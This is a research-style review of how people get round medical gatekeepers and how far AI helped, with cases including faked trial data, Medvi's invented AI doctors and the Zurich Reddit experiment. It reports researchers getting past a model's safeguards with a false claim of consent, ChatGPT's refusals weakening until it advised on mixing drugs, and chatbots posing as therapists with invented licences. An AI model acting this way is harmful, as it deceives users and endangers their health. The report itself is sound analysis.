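The study shows that a developer can't guarantee how a model will behave just by writing the permitted use into its instructions. But emergencies are an unusually hard test of whether a model follows instructions. If a bystander asks about an overdose, most people would want the chatbot to recommend naloxone, which reverses it, whatever its legal category. Newer models may also follow such instructions more reliably. The study didn't measure uplift, because no patient or doctor used the advice, and it didn't involve deceiving a gatekeeper, because nobody submitted the software to the FDA.

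Later legal arguments concern products built for patients. Martin and Peile (2026), in *AI in Medicine*, argue that OpenAI's ChatGPT Health is an unregulated medical device because its intended use includes diagnosis from symptoms. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) argues that the measured danger of such a product depends partly on how it is tested.

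### Novices in a laboratory

Someone who wants to make a biological treatment at home needs practical skill as well as advice. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks in an equipped laboratory to attempt a series of biology tasks. The researchers randomly assigned about half to use only the internet and let the others also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters turned off.

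Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it. Because so few people finished, the researchers later pooled the results of all the tasks. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62 times. The results are therefore consistent with AI helping a good deal or hindering slightly. However, people with AI tended to get further before they stopped.

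The same models had scored well on written biology tests, so a model's knowledge was again a poor guide to what a beginner could do with it. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any other resource, including any single AI model, and the AI users rated the models less helpful as the weeks passed. In White's much smaller study of peptide injections, most people with access to AI likewise could not do an unfamiliar physical task correctly.

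Home experimenters might do worse than these participants, who had a full laboratory and a stock of materials, though a determined person could practise for longer than eight weeks. The result also reflects the models of mid-2025, and those of late 2026 are much stronger at planning and at solving problems over long projects. A better model would still not give its user manual skill, but it might be better at working out what had gone wrong from a description or photograph.

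The trial did not involve deceiving anyone. Researchers have also tested AI against the checks that suppliers use to screen orders.

### Invented trial data

In November 2023, a team led by the ophthalmologist Giuseppe Giannaccare showed that GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, could invent clinical trial results when paired with a tool for running statistical calculations. AiScholar's *ChatGPT generates fake data set to support scientific hypothesis* (2023) reports that the fake data compared two eye operations and wrongly indicated that one was better. The team said the work took a few minutes.

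According to the Canadian website Pieuvre, Nature asked Jack Wilkinson, a biostatistician who specialises in detecting dubious data, to examine the dataset. Wilkinson said that "to an untrained eye" it certainly looked real (AIPressRoom). Closer checks showed that it was fabricated. For example, too many of the patients' ages ended in 7 or 8, whereas the last digits of real ages should be spread fairly evenly. Journal reviewers seldom examine data in that much detail.

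The blog post *Can ChatGPT generate a RCT dataset that isn't recognized by forensic experts?* called Nature's coverage of the demonstration misleading and argued that a credible dataset is much harder to make than the coverage implied.

Scimex's *Fake medical datasets created by ChatGPT are pretty hard to spot* describes a follow-up experiment in which Italian and German researchers made 12 fake datasets with GPT-4o. They found 103 signs of fakery, an average of between eight and nine per dataset. Some patients had names that did not match their recorded sex, some had visited the clinic at weekends, and some had ages that did not fit their dates. After the researchers refined the datasets with a customised version of ChatGPT, there were far fewer errors, and four of the 12 datasets appeared completely authentic.

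The model's ability to fake data improved considerably between the two experiments, at least with expert direction. How much AI helps fraudsters is harder to judge, because neither experiment compared people faking data with and without it. The researchers knew which errors a forensic check looks for, and a fraudster without that knowledge might have stopped at the first version. A skilled fraudster could already have invented plausible data by hand, and would mainly save time.

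Neither experiment tried to deceive a regulator. A journal may see only a spreadsheet, but since 1962 American law has required investigators to keep records of who received an experimental drug. An inspector can ask for those records and look for the patients, so even a statistically perfect dataset fails inspection if the patients don't exist. The greater danger may be that someone uses AI to alter inconvenient results from a real trial, because most of the records would be genuine.

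### Fake scans, references and testimonials

*Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* (Baydili, Tasci and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which 17 radiologists tried to tell real X-rays from AI-generated ones. They were right 75% of the time when the fakes came from GPT-4o, and 70% when they came from RoentGen, a model built to generate chest X-rays. The researchers also tested language models as detectors, and none identified every fake.

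These figures measure accuracy across both real and fake images, so they don't show what share of the fakes the radiologists caught. The radiologists were also looking for fakes, and a doctor reading a scan to diagnose a patient would probably miss more.

Invented references are much easier to catch. In another study that Baydili and colleagues describe, GPT-4o wrote six reviews on mental health topics with 176 citations. Thirty-five referred to publications that did not exist, and 64 of the other 141 contained errors. An ethics board could find the invented ones by looking up each citation, though the board that approved the GAO's fictitious device did not make even a simple check like that.

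Sellers may have more use for AI that deceives patients, who have no forensic tools. The same review describes researchers who used a public language model to write 102 misleading articles about vaccines and e-cigarettes in 65 minutes. They also had models invent testimonials from patients and doctors. In an experiment with 697 people, participants were more likely to believe false tweets written by GPT-3, a model that predates ChatGPT, than false tweets written by humans. But Baydili and colleagues found very little evidence connecting AI-made misinformation to lasting changes in behaviour or to clinical harm. A misleading article only helps a seller if someone sees it, believes it and buys the product.

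### Which gatekeepers better fakes would fool

None of these experiments sent AI-made evidence to a working regulator, ethics board or online clinic, so they can't show how often one would accept it. The undercover tests done without AI give some idea of where such evidence would matter.

AI would make the least difference where gatekeepers already check very little, as in Chetty's study, where nearly all the websites prescribed a weight-loss drug to the simulated patient. AI might help more when a patient doesn't qualify for the drug.

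AI would make a greater difference with gatekeepers who read carefully but rely on documents, such as the two ethics boards that questioned the GAO's fake study. The same is true of the few telehealth sites that ask for a full-body photograph, because an image model could alter it to match the weight the patient claims.

AI-made documents help an applicant less when the gatekeeper checks a source the applicant doesn't control, such as a record of the patient's other prescriptions. But the gatekeeper can still ignore that record, as one of the weight-loss sites did.

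## AI in real cases of bypass, 2025 and 2026

By 2026, journalists, doctors and litigants had documented a handful of cases in which people used AI to sell, obtain or test a treatment. Some clearly bypassed regulation, while others turned out to be less of a bypass than the headlines suggested. In most cases, AI did a smaller share of the work than the first reports implied.

### A drug seller with two employees

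Medvi is an American website that sells compounded weight-loss drugs. Matthew Gallagher, who had earlier run a wristwatch company, opened it in September 2024 after two months of preparation. The Star's *How AI helped 1 man (and his brother) build a US$1.8 billion* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times profile, reports that he spent $20,000 on software and the first month of marketing. In 2025 Medvi had $401 million in sales, 250,000 customers and a profit of $65 million. The Times checked these figures against the company's accounts. Gallagher's only employee was his younger brother.

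Gallagher used more than a dozen AI tools to write the website's code and text, generate pictures and videos for advertisements, and answer customers. The tools did not prescribe or make any drugs. For that, he paid two companies, CareValidate and OpenLoop Health, which connect sellers with doctors and pharmacies and handle shipping and legal compliance.

The customer service chatbot sometimes made up prices, which Gallagher honoured, and told people that Medvi sold hair-loss drugs when it didn't. It also forwarded anyone who asked for a human to Gallagher's own phone, and he took more than 1,000 calls before handing that work to the two platforms. As Medvi grew, he replaced its AI accounting tools with an accounting firm and hired a law firm, media agencies and two contract engineers.

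Hims & Hers, an older company in the same business, had 2,442 employees and $2.4 billion in revenue, or about $1 million per employee. Medvi's revenue per employee was $200 million. Much of that gap probably exists because other companies employed the people who checked Medvi's patients, filled its vials and eventually answered its phones.

### Invented doctors and borrowed patients

In April 2026 a trade journalist searched for Medvi in Meta's public ad library and found more than 5,000 active ads. Buntz (2026), in *The New York Times spotlighted MEDVi*, reports that many ran under the names of doctors who apparently did not exist. One, "Dr. Robert Whitworth", had a Facebook page categorised as an entertainment website, with a Montana address that does not seem to exist. Another was called "Professor Albust Dongledore". Several of these doctors used identical scripts. After Business Insider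 asked Gallagher about the ads, the number of active ads fell to about 2,800.

Medvi's own website had used before-and-after weight-loss photographs that had circulated online for years, with new faces added by AI. It also listed real doctors, at least one of whom, Tzvi Doron, told the news site Futurism that he had nothing to do with the company. The company acknowledged in small print at the bottom of the site that people in its advertisements might be "actors or AI portraying doctors".

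The fake doctors were there to persuade customers. None of this deceived a gatekeeper, and a licensed clinician still had to sign each prescription. But the fake doctors may have weakened a different safeguard, because a patient who thinks a doctor has already recommended a drug has less reason to ask another doctor about it.

### The FDA's letter and Medvi's reply

On February 20, 2026, the FDA sent Medvi a warning letter, which Moon, Alkire and Close list as one of a series of about 30 to telehealth companies. The FDA objected that the website made Medvi look like the maker of its drugs, when pharmacies made them, and that phrases such as "same active ingredient as Wegovy" falsely implied that the agency had approved or evaluated the compounded versions. The letter did not concern AI or the invented doctors. FDA's *Warning Letter* (2026) to a seller called Join Josie, dated the same day,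 makes the same kind of complaint about a website the agency reviewed in December 2025.

Gallagher replied publicly in April, after the Times profile had drawn criticism. He said the website belonged to an affiliate, an outside marketer who sends customers to a company for a fee, and that Medvi itself had "never received a letter from the FDA". Harrison Dupré, in *AI-Powered Drug Marketer Medvi Responds After Allegations About Fake Doctors and Patients*, gives several reasons to doubt this. The FDA had addressed the letter to Medvi's legal entity. The supposed affiliate's site had directed customers' questions to Medvi's main email address. In December 2025, when the FDA looked at the affiliate's site, Medvi's main homepage showed the same AI-generated pictures of Medvi-branded bottles. Harrison Dupré asked Gallagher who the affiliate was and when it had taken over the site, but got no answer.

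Gallagher also said he had only recently learned of ads with AI-generated doctors. Buntz points out that five days earlier, Gallagher had defended such images on social media, comparing them to the stock photographs of doctors that advertisers have always used.

### What the lawsuits add

The most serious claim about the drugs themselves is that Medvi's tirzepatide tablets don't work. Tirzepatide is approved as an injection. In a *Class Action Complaint* (2025) filed in federal court in Delaware that November, Darby Day, who bought the tablets in North Carolina, calls them "modern-day snake oil" and alleges that digestive enzymes destroy the drug before it can reach the blood. Rybelsus, an approved tablet of the related drug semaglutide, needs a special ingredient to get even about 1% of the dose absorbed. Jon Slotkin, a neurosurgeon and hospital executive, told Harrison Dupré that there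 was no published evidence of weight loss from compounded tirzepatide tablets.

Day is suing OpenLoop and a pharmacy, Triad Rx, but not Medvi, which he describes as one of dozens of nearly identical websites selling the same pills. The defendants have asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that compounding is legal, according to Fierce Healthcare's *White-label telehealth provider, pharmacy sued over 'snake oil' compounded oral GLP-1*. That argument answers only part of the complaint, because a pharmacy can be allowed to make a tablet that has no effect.

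Other plaintiffs have sued Medvi over its marketing. *The MEDVi Files* (Keeler, 2026) reviews the court filings. Two people sued over unwanted text messages, and one of them dropped the case. In March 2026, Dallas James sued under California's anti-spam law over an email that gave its sender's address as "123 Wellness Blvd, Healthtown, USA". James is asking for $1,000 per email on behalf of at least 100,000 people. If a court awarded that in full, Medvi would owe at least $100 million, more than its 2025 profit. The FDA's letter carried no fine. Law360's *Jeff S. Westerman (Burbank, CA)*, a list of one lawyer's cases, shows another suit against Medvi in the same federal district on April 21, but not what it alleges.

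The Offer, a Canadian affiliate marketer, signed a contract with Medvi in September 2024, the month Medvi opened. It says it brought in "tens of millions of dollars in revenues to Medvi per month". A competitor of Medvi's then bought The Offer's business, and Medvi refused to pay The Offer's last two invoices, about $1.06 million in total. Gallagher said in a sworn declaration that Medvi had the money and chose not to pay. In March 2026 a judge let The Offer attach Medvi's and Gallagher's assets to secure the debt.

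Medvi's sales averaged about $33 million a month in 2025. If The Offer's claim is roughly right, a large part of the growth that made Medvi famous came from a conventional marketing firm paid for each customer. The Offer was suing for money, so it had a reason to exaggerate. Gallagher told Business Insider in 2026, after the two had fallen out, that affiliates accounted for "maybe 30%" of Medvi's advertising.

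### Whether Medvi needed AI

Nearly everything Medvi did had been done before. Hims and its competitors had been selling drugs online through networks of doctors for almost a decade. By early 2022, months before ChatGPT was released, another telehealth company, NextMed, was selling access to GLP-1 prescriptions, according to Kelley Drye's *The FTC Takes a ShOt at Telehealth Program for Allegedly Deceptive Pricing*. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) later alleged that NextMed had posted fake positive reviews and used before-and-after photographs of people who were not its customers and had not taken the drugs. The company and its principals agreed to pay $150,000. In September 2025 consumer groups asked the FTC to investigate Medvi and five other telehealth companies, according to Moneywise. Their *Petition for an Investigation and Enforcement Action Against Online Telehealth Platforms* (2025),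 from the National Consumers League and 12 other organisations, complained of deceptive marketing across the industry.

OpenLoop probably mattered more than any of the AI tools. Its chief executive says it serves more than 100 organisations. According to Keeler, its marketing guide offers new sellers page layouts, a marketing plan, prescribers, a pharmacy and payment processing. Someone without AI could have opened a shop using these services, but would have had to pay a programmer, a copywriter and a few customer service staff, which might have cost several hundred thousand dollars in the first year. That would deter some people, but it is small compared with $65 million in profit.

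AI made Medvi cheaper to start and probably quicker to expand, and it let one person keep control and most of the profit. In the economic model of bypass, AI cut the cost of know-how, while OpenLoop and CareValidate had already made the intermediary cheap. If prescribers had been scarce or hard to persuade, a better website would not have helped much.

### A cancer vaccine for a dog

Paul Conyngham's case attracted attention because an amateur seemed to have done the work of a drug company. Conyngham, an Australian data analyst with experience in machine learning but none in biology, had a dog called Rosie with terminal skin cancer. After surgery and chemotherapy failed, he asked ChatGPT for help and settled on a personalised mRNA vaccine, which prompts the immune system to attack proteins found only on the tumour.

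Roberts, in *ChatGPT and AlphaFold Help Design Personalized Vaccine for Dog with Cancer*, explains how the work was divided. Conyngham paid the University of New South Wales several thousand Australian dollars to sequence the tumour's DNA. He then used ChatGPT to help him search the data for mutated proteins that the immune system might recognise. To help choose among them, he used AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes. Pall Thordarson's laboratory at the same university made the mRNA and packaged it in tiny fat particles. The laboratory had made hundreds of mRNA molecules before, but never a cancer vaccine. It finished this one within two months.

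Conyngham also had to get ethics approval to treat Rosie. He told Australian reporters that this was harder than designing the vaccine, and that he spent his evenings on the application for about three months. In the end he relied on an existing approval held by Rachel Allavena, a veterinary researcher at the University of Queensland, to test experimental immune treatments in dogs. Rosie received the vaccine at the university.

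Rosie's largest tumours shrank drastically, and within a month, Conyngham said, she jumped a fence to chase a rabbit. But she also received a checkpoint inhibitor, a drug that stops tumours from switching off the immune system, and Thordarson told Roberts that it is difficult to say which treatment did more. Steven Lin, a cancer specialist in Texas who was not involved, raised the possibility that the mRNA helped by making the tumours more sensitive to the checkpoint inhibitor, an effect his group has found with ordinary COVID-19 mRNA vaccines. In that case, the targets that Conyngham and the models picked may not have mattered. The cancer was not cured, and the team began working on boosters for the remaining tumours.

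Conyngham almost certainly could not have chosen the vaccine targets without AI, at least not in a few months. Thordarson thought it remarkable that someone with no background in biology had done that part. A specialist could have done it without AI, since researchers had been choosing vaccine targets with free software for years. AI gave Conyngham real uplift, more than the laboratory trial with novices found. However, he was an experienced data analyst, and his part of the project was data analysis, while professionals did the physical work.

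He also did not bypass anyone, since the laboratory would make the vaccine and the vet would inject it only with an ethics approval in place. A person trying the same thing on themselves would also depend on a laboratory, at least until commercial suppliers of made-to-order mRNA stop asking what it is for.

### Sid Sijbrandij's cancer

Sid Sijbrandij, a co-founder of the software company GitLab, has done something similar as a patient, as Elliot Hershberg describes in a 2026 essay, *Going Founder Mode on Cancer*. Doctors found a bone cancer in Sijbrandij's spine in 2022. It came back in 2024 after surgery, radiation and chemotherapy, and they had no standard treatment left to offer and no trial he could join. He stepped down as chief executive, hired people to manage his care and research full time, and had his tumour tested in far more detail than is usual in a hospital. The tests showed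 a protein that an experimental radioactive drug could target, and he travelled to Germany for the drug. The tumour shrank enough for surgeons to remove it, and he has since reported no sign of the disease.

Sijbrandij has said that he used ChatGPT to help make sense of his records and test results. It is hard to argue that this was decisive, since he could also afford to have scientists work on his case. He relied mostly on money and on people who knew which doctor abroad to call. Treatment in another country is one of the oldest lawful ways around a slow regulator, and desperate rich patients used it long before language models existed.

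Sijbrandij had several treatments, so, as with Rosie, nobody can say how much each one contributed. He has at least made his data public, unlike most patients who treat themselves. If AI does change cases like his, it will probably be by doing some of his staff's work, such as reading papers and drafting requests to manufacturers, for patients who have no staff. Those patients would still have to find a doctor willing to give the drug and a way to pay for it.

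### An experiment on Reddit users

Unlike Conyngham, who waited for ethics approval, researchers at the University of Zurich departed from their ethics review. Their experiment tested persuasion rather than a drug, but it was subject to the same kind of oversight.

Between November 2024 and March 2025, the researchers posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue them out of an opinion. They did not tell the users, and the forum bans undisclosed AI comments. Some accounts used false identities, including a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to the Black Lives Matter movement. For some comments, the researchers used a second model to guess the target's age, sex, ethnicity, location and politics from their earlier posts, so that the first model could tailor its argument.

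The university's ethics committee reviewed the project in April 2024. According to the university, the committee called it exceptionally challenging and advised the researchers to justify their method better, inform participants as far as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules. This advice was not binding. The forum's moderators said in April 2025 that the plan the committee reviewed involved arguments based on people's general values, and that the researchers switched to personalised arguments without going back to the committee.

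The researchers also had to get past the model's safeguards, so their instructions falsely stated that the users had given informed consent and agreed to donate their data. The model had no way to check this. A dishonest investigator might tell an ethics board the same lie, but the board could ask to see the consent forms.

In a draft paper, the researchers reported that the AI comments changed people's minds three to six times as often as human comments did. They argued that the risks were small, that a person had read every comment before posting it, and that society needs to know how persuasive such systems are. The last point is reasonable, but they could have tested persuasiveness on volunteers, as other teams have done. The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning, and the team agreed not to publish.

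Covert experiments on internet users don't require AI. In 2014 Facebook and Cornell University researchers reported that they had altered what nearly 700,000 people saw in their news feeds to find out whether it affected their mood. Cornell's ethics board had decided it did not need to review the study, because Facebook had run it. But without AI, the Zurich team would have needed many writers to research each target and compose a tailored reply. With AI, a small group could do this, presumably on a modest budget, and very few people who might have objected had to know about it.

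### Injuries after advice from a chatbot

A few people have come to serious harm after asking a chatbot about drugs or chemicals. In the best-documented case, a 60-year-old American man wanted to remove chloride from his diet. After consulting ChatGPT, he replaced his table salt with sodium bromide bought online and ate it for three months. He arrived at a hospital convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him, began to hallucinate and spent three weeks there. He had bromism, a form of poisoning that was common when people took bromide as a sedative but became rare after American regulators removed bromide from over-the-counter medicines. His doctors, Audrey Eichenberger and colleagues, described the case in a medical journal in August 2025.

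The doctors never saw his conversation with ChatGPT. When they asked an older version of the model a similar question, it named bromide as a possible substitute for chloride and gave no specific health warning, though it said the context mattered. Bromide can replace chloride in some uses, such as cleaning. A web search might have misled him in the same way. A pharmacist or doctor would have asked why he wanted to know.

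In January 2026 the news site SFGate reported that Sam Nelson, a 19-year-old Californian student, had died of an overdose in May 2025 after mixing alcohol with other depressants. His mother gave the reporters his ChatGPT logs, which covered about 18 months of questions about recreational drugs. At first ChatGPT refused and told him to seek help. Later, as he rephrased his questions and kept returning to the subject, it began advising him on how to take and combine drugs.

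Nobody can be sure that Nelson would have lived without ChatGPT, because young people died of such mixtures long before chatbots existed, and online forums have given out similar advice for decades. In the logs, however, a safeguard weakened as requests were repeated, whereas a doctor who gets the same request 20 times is likely to become more worried about the patient.

Indian newspapers reported another case that January. A man in Delhi had taken HIV prevention drugs on a chatbot's advice after a sexual encounter and developed a life-threatening skin reaction. Doctors do prescribe these drugs for that purpose, after tests and with monitoring, so the chatbot's suggestion was not absurd. But a local pharmacist, the last person who could have stopped him, reportedly sold him the whole course without a prescription.

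These cases are too few and too different to support any estimate of risk. In each case, the person could get the substance without a professional's consent even before asking the chatbot anything.

### Therapy chatbots sold as wellness products

In the other cases, AI helped someone sell or find a treatment. A therapy chatbot is itself the treatment, so the bypass could not have happened without AI.

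An app marketed as a treatment for depression or an anxiety disorder may need FDA authorisation. Under the agency's policy on general wellness products, a low-risk app marketed only for relaxation or stress management does not. The wording in the app store could therefore determine which of two apps needs authorisation, even if both have much the same conversation with a depressed user. The FDA had not authorised any mental health device based on generative AI by November 2025, when one of its advisory committees met to discuss the subject.

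Woebot is the usual example of how FDA regulation affects a company's incentives. The psychologist Alison Darcy launched it in 2017 as a mental health chatbot with human-written replies, and about 1.5 million people used it. The company sought FDA authorization for a version of the app but shut the app down in June 2025. Darcy told the news site STAT that this was largely because of the cost and difficulty of meeting the FDA's requirements. She also said that AI was moving faster than the agency could work out how to regulate it. Meanwhile, people were using ChatGPT for mental health problems, and OpenAI had never sought FDA authorization for it.

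Some chatbots went well beyond wellness and claimed to be licensed therapists. In April 2025 Samantha Cole of 404 Media found user-made chatbots on Instagram that did this and made up licence numbers when she asked for proof. AI can't supply a stem cell clinic or a telehealth company with a licence, but a chatbot can claim to have one, and many users will not check. Several states have since passed laws on chatbots that pose as therapists.

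There is some evidence that these products can help. Researchers at Dartmouth College randomly assigned 210 adults with symptoms of depression, anxiety or an eating disorder either to use Therabot, a chatbot they had built to treat such symptoms, or to wait. After eight weeks, symptoms of depression had fallen by an average of 51% among Therabot users with depression, much more than in the waiting group. A waiting list is a weak comparison, because people may improve just from doing something about their problem. Staff also read Therabot's messages and stepped in when necessary, which the maker of a cheap wellness app is unlikely to do.

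Jared Moore and colleagues, mostly at Stanford University, tested general models and commercial therapy chatbots in 2025 and found that they sometimes went along with a user's delusions or missed signs that the user was suicidal. Human therapists given the same messages did considerably better. But many people who turn to a chatbot can't afford a therapist or would have to wait months for one. For them, a mediocre chatbot might be better than nothing, or it might be worse if it agrees with whatever they believe when they are most unwell. The trials so far are too short and too well supervised to show which.

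### How many people ask AI instead of a clinician

OpenAI said in January 2026 that more than 40 million people a day ask ChatGPT health questions. That figure includes doctors checking a reference and students doing homework, so it doesn't show how many people used ChatGPT instead of seeing a clinician.

In a poll published in March 2026 by KFF, a health research organisation, about a third of American adults had used a chatbot for health information in the past year. About four in ten of those who had asked about physical health, and nearly six in ten of those who had asked about mental health, had not followed up with a professional. Julie Ayre and colleagues surveyed about 2,000 Australians in 2024 and found that roughly one in ten had used ChatGPT for health information in the previous six months. Most of those users had asked at least one question that would normally call for a clinician's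 advice, such as what their symptoms meant or what to do about them.

Ryan McBain and colleagues reported in November 2025 that 13% of Americans aged 12 to 21, an estimated 5.4 million people, had asked a chatbot for advice when they felt sad, angry or nervous. More than nine in ten of them said the advice had helped, though they can't judge whether advice is sound by whether it made them feel better.

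Not everyone who didn't follow up with a doctor should be counted as having bypassed one. Many health questions don't need a doctor, and someone who learns from a chatbot that a rash is harmless has saved time for themselves and the doctor. Without a chatbot, others would have searched the web or done nothing. The surveys also don't measure how many people went on to take a prescription drug that no clinician had agreed to, which matters most here. Adding a question about this to the next survey would cost fairly little.

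### Which cases come to light

These cases are not a fair sample of what people do with AI, and the bias runs in more than one direction.

Medvi became known because it made a lot of money and Gallagher agreed to show the Times his accounts. It also fitted a prediction by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that AI would soon make a one-person billion-dollar company possible. Newspapers don't profile someone who spent $20,000 on the same tools, contracted with the same doctors and attracted 40 customers. If there were hundreds of people like that, AI is a much less reliable way into the drug business than Medvi's success suggests. Rosie's story has the same problem, because dog owners whose AI-designed treatments failed, or who gave up at the ethics form, have no reason to call a newspaper.

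Injuries are recorded when someone goes to hospital and tells a doctor about the chatbot, or when a parent finds the logs. A milder reaction goes unrecorded if the patient just stops taking the drug. There are also no case reports about people who asked a chatbot whether they could combine two medicines, were told not to, and didn't. With tens of millions of health questions a day, there could be a great many unrecorded cases of both kinds.

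The cases most relevant to gatekeepers are the hardest to detect. If someone has used AI to get a false medical history past an online clinic, or false animal data past an ethics board, the deception worked because nobody noticed it. Even on a public forum with volunteer moderators and millions of members, the people arguing with the Zurich team's accounts learned of the experiment only after the researchers told the moderators.

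## Before-and-after studies of policies against bypass

A bypass that nobody detects leaves no record, but a policy against bypass can still affect things that officials already record, such as deaths, prices and hospital admissions. Governments rarely test a drug policy by introducing it in randomly chosen regions, so researchers usually have to look for a natural experiment, in which a law or a raid changes conditions on a known date, or in some places more than others, for reasons unconnected with the outcome they are measuring.

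The effect of a policy is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. Nobody can observe the second, so researchers estimate it, most simply by extending the old trend. In an interrupted time series, they fit one line to the years before the policy and another to the years after:

outcome = *a* + *b* × time + *c* × (0 before the policy, 1 after) + *d* × time since the policy

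Here *a* and *b* are the level and trend before the policy, *c* is a sudden step when it starts, and *d* is the change in slope afterwards. A step on the start date is more convincing than a change in slope, because few other causes act overnight. Something else could still have changed in the same month, so a careful study also includes a comparison group that the policy did not affect. If both groups fall together, the policy probably isn't the reason.

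Nobody designed the policies below with AI in mind. Most of them discouraged bypass by raising the cost of materials or an intermediary, increasing the expected penalty, or requiring more time and effort. AI reduces some of these obstacles much more than others. The rest of the policies offered people a lawful alternative.

### Smaller packs of paracetamol

In September 1998 the UK limited packs of paracetamol (acetaminophen in the US) to 32 tablets in pharmacies and 16 in other shops. An overdose can destroy the liver, and many people who overdose do so on impulse, with whatever is in the house. The rule didn't require anyone's consent, and a buyer could still get more at a second shop. It is the best-studied case of a government making a medicine slightly less convenient to buy.

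Gunnell, Hawton and Bennewith (2013), in *A multicentre programme of clinical and public health research*, tracked suicides and deaths of undetermined intent in England and Wales until the end of 2009. They found about 17 fewer deaths per quarter than the earlier trend predicted, a 43% reduction, or 765 fewer deaths over 11 years. A more cautious calculation, which assumed that deaths would otherwise have stayed level instead of rising, gave a 36% reduction.

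The number of people arriving at an Oxford hospital after a non-fatal paracetamol overdose did not fall, so the limit seems to have made overdoses smaller without making them less common. Consistent with this, an earlier study, *UK legislation on analgesic packs*, found 20% fewer large paracetamol overdoses in the second and third years.

Morgan, Griffiths and Majeed (2007), in *Interrupted Time-Series Analysis of Regulations to Reduce Paracetamol (Acetaminophen) Poisoning*, had studied the same policy with data to 2004 and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They also saw a sudden drop in paracetamol deaths, but deaths involving aspirin and antidepressants had dropped in much the same way, so they found little evidence that the pack limit was the cause.

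Buckley and Gunnell (2007), in *Does Restricting Pack Size of Paracetamol (Acetaminophen) Reduce Suicides?*, replied that deaths from aspirin and antidepressants were poor comparisons. The same law had restricted aspirin packs, so a fall in aspirin deaths might be evidence that the law worked. Doctors were also switching patients to newer antidepressants that are less dangerous in overdose. Gunnell then co-wrote the longer study, which found that deaths from other drugs fell by 25%, but gradually, with no sudden drop in 1998. Adjusting for that decline barely changed the result for paracetamol.

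Other evidence is less favourable. The step disappears if the analysis treats the policy as starting in January 1998, when manufacturers began changing their packs. Studies in Scotland found no effect on deaths. Ireland set lower limits than the UK, but overdoses there were about the same size because people generally took more packs. Compliance was also inconsistent. Buckley and Gunnell cite a London study in which 46% of overdose patients had bought potentially toxic amounts in ways that went against the spirit of the rules.

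A recent overview of reviews, *Effectiveness of suicide means restriction*, describes one review in which hospital admissions for self-poisoning fell by 11% to 31% in five of six studies. The review's evidence on deaths was mixed, but later studies linked the limit to fewer deaths. Paracetamol overdoses still lead to an estimated 50,000 hospital presentations a year in England, according to *Self-poisoning with paracetamol in England*.

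The limit probably saved lives, though perhaps fewer than 765, by making impulsive people find another shop when a delay matters a great deal. Many of the small obstacles in drug regulation are instead forms and questionnaires, the kind AI is best at removing.

### Cutting off card payments

A choke point is a service that many evaders need and few firms supply. Banks that collected customers' card payments were the choke point for websites selling drugs illegally in the early 2010s. One large online pharmacy received more than 95% of its revenue through card networks, and three banks handled payments for the sites behind more than 95% of spam emails.

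In *Priceless*, McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues (2012) studied what happened when someone interfered with those banks. Over about two years, they tried to place 676 orders with 25 pharmacy networks and 15 sellers of counterfeit software, and card issuers told them which bank had processed each payment. Meanwhile, Visa tightened its rules for high-risk sellers, and in November 2011 brand owners began complaining to the card networks about particular merchant accounts. The researchers obtained the dates of about 170 complaints, so they could see how the sellers reacted.

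Systematic complaints by one large software company nearly ended card sales of counterfeit software by the networks in the study. Campaigns against the pharmacies were less careful and did less damage. Some networks closed, others turned to riskier ways of taking payment, and fewer customers completed their orders. Many pharmacies changed banks. A Latvian bank closed nearly all its accounts of this kind in February 2011, and sellers later used banks in Mauritius, Georgia and China.

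Even so, sellers lost money and time when they had to change banks. A seller who loses a bank may forfeit hundreds of thousands of dollars that the bank was holding back to cover refunds, then spend weeks finding another, whereas they can replace a web address in minutes for a few dollars. AI can make new websites even cheaper, but it can't replace the forfeited money. It might help sellers find a new bank by writing convincing paperwork for a shell company.

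The study measured payments and doesn't show whether disappointed customers bought their drugs elsewhere or whether anyone's health improved. Some sellers had learned to spot undercover buyers, so they may have refused some orders out of suspicion rather than because of payment trouble. The data stop in mid-2012, too soon to show whether the pharmacies recovered.

Krebs on Security (2012) took the results to suggest that brand owners could do more with their existing tools than Congress could with tougher laws. This approach depends on there being a brand owner. Novo Nordisk has a strong reason to pursue sellers of copied semaglutide, but BPC-157 has no approved version. No company therefore has sales to protect from the grey market or a motive to pay for hundreds of test purchases, so a regulator would have to make them.

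### Closing two chemical suppliers

In May 1995, the Drug Enforcement Administration shut down two companies that may have supplied more than half of the raw materials for American methamphetamine. The economists Carlos Dobkin and Nancy Nicosia studied the effects, mostly using data from California. The price of methamphetamine tripled, and its purity fell from about 90% to 20%. Hospital admissions linked to amphetamines dropped by half, and admissions for drug treatment dropped by about a third.

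The changes were so large and sudden that it's hard to think of another explanation. But the price returned to its old level within four months. Purity and hospital admissions were nearly back to their old levels within 18 months, as producers found other sources.

A government could hardly hope for more from a single raid, since two firms rarely control half of a market's raw materials. The effect didn't last because nothing prevented new suppliers from replacing them. The raid still prevented many hospital admissions over 18 months, and a regulator able to repeat it whenever a new supplier grew large might keep the price up. The raw material for grey-market peptides comes from many overseas factories, so there may be no equivalent pair of firms to close.

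### OxyContin and heroin

In August 2010 the maker of OxyContin, a prescription opioid, replaced its tablets with a version that was harder to crush. People who misused the drug had often crushed it to snort or inject it. Misuse of OxyContin fell after the change.

Abby Alpert, David Powell and Rosalie Liccardo Pacula compared states by their rates of OxyContin misuse before 2010. The new tablet arrived everywhere at once, but it had a larger effect where more people had been misusing the old one. Those states had the largest falls in misuse and the largest rises in heroin deaths. William Evans, Ethan Lieber and Patrick Power used different methods and found that heroin deaths started to climb the month after the change. They estimated that each opioid death the new tablet prevented was replaced by a heroin death.

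Nationally, heroin deaths rose from about 3,000 in 2010 to almost 13,000 in 2015. Some of the increase had causes other than the new tablet. Heroin was becoming easier to get, and dealers had begun mixing it with fentanyl, a much stronger opioid. But those trends alone don't explain why deaths rose most steeply in the states that had relied most on OxyContin.

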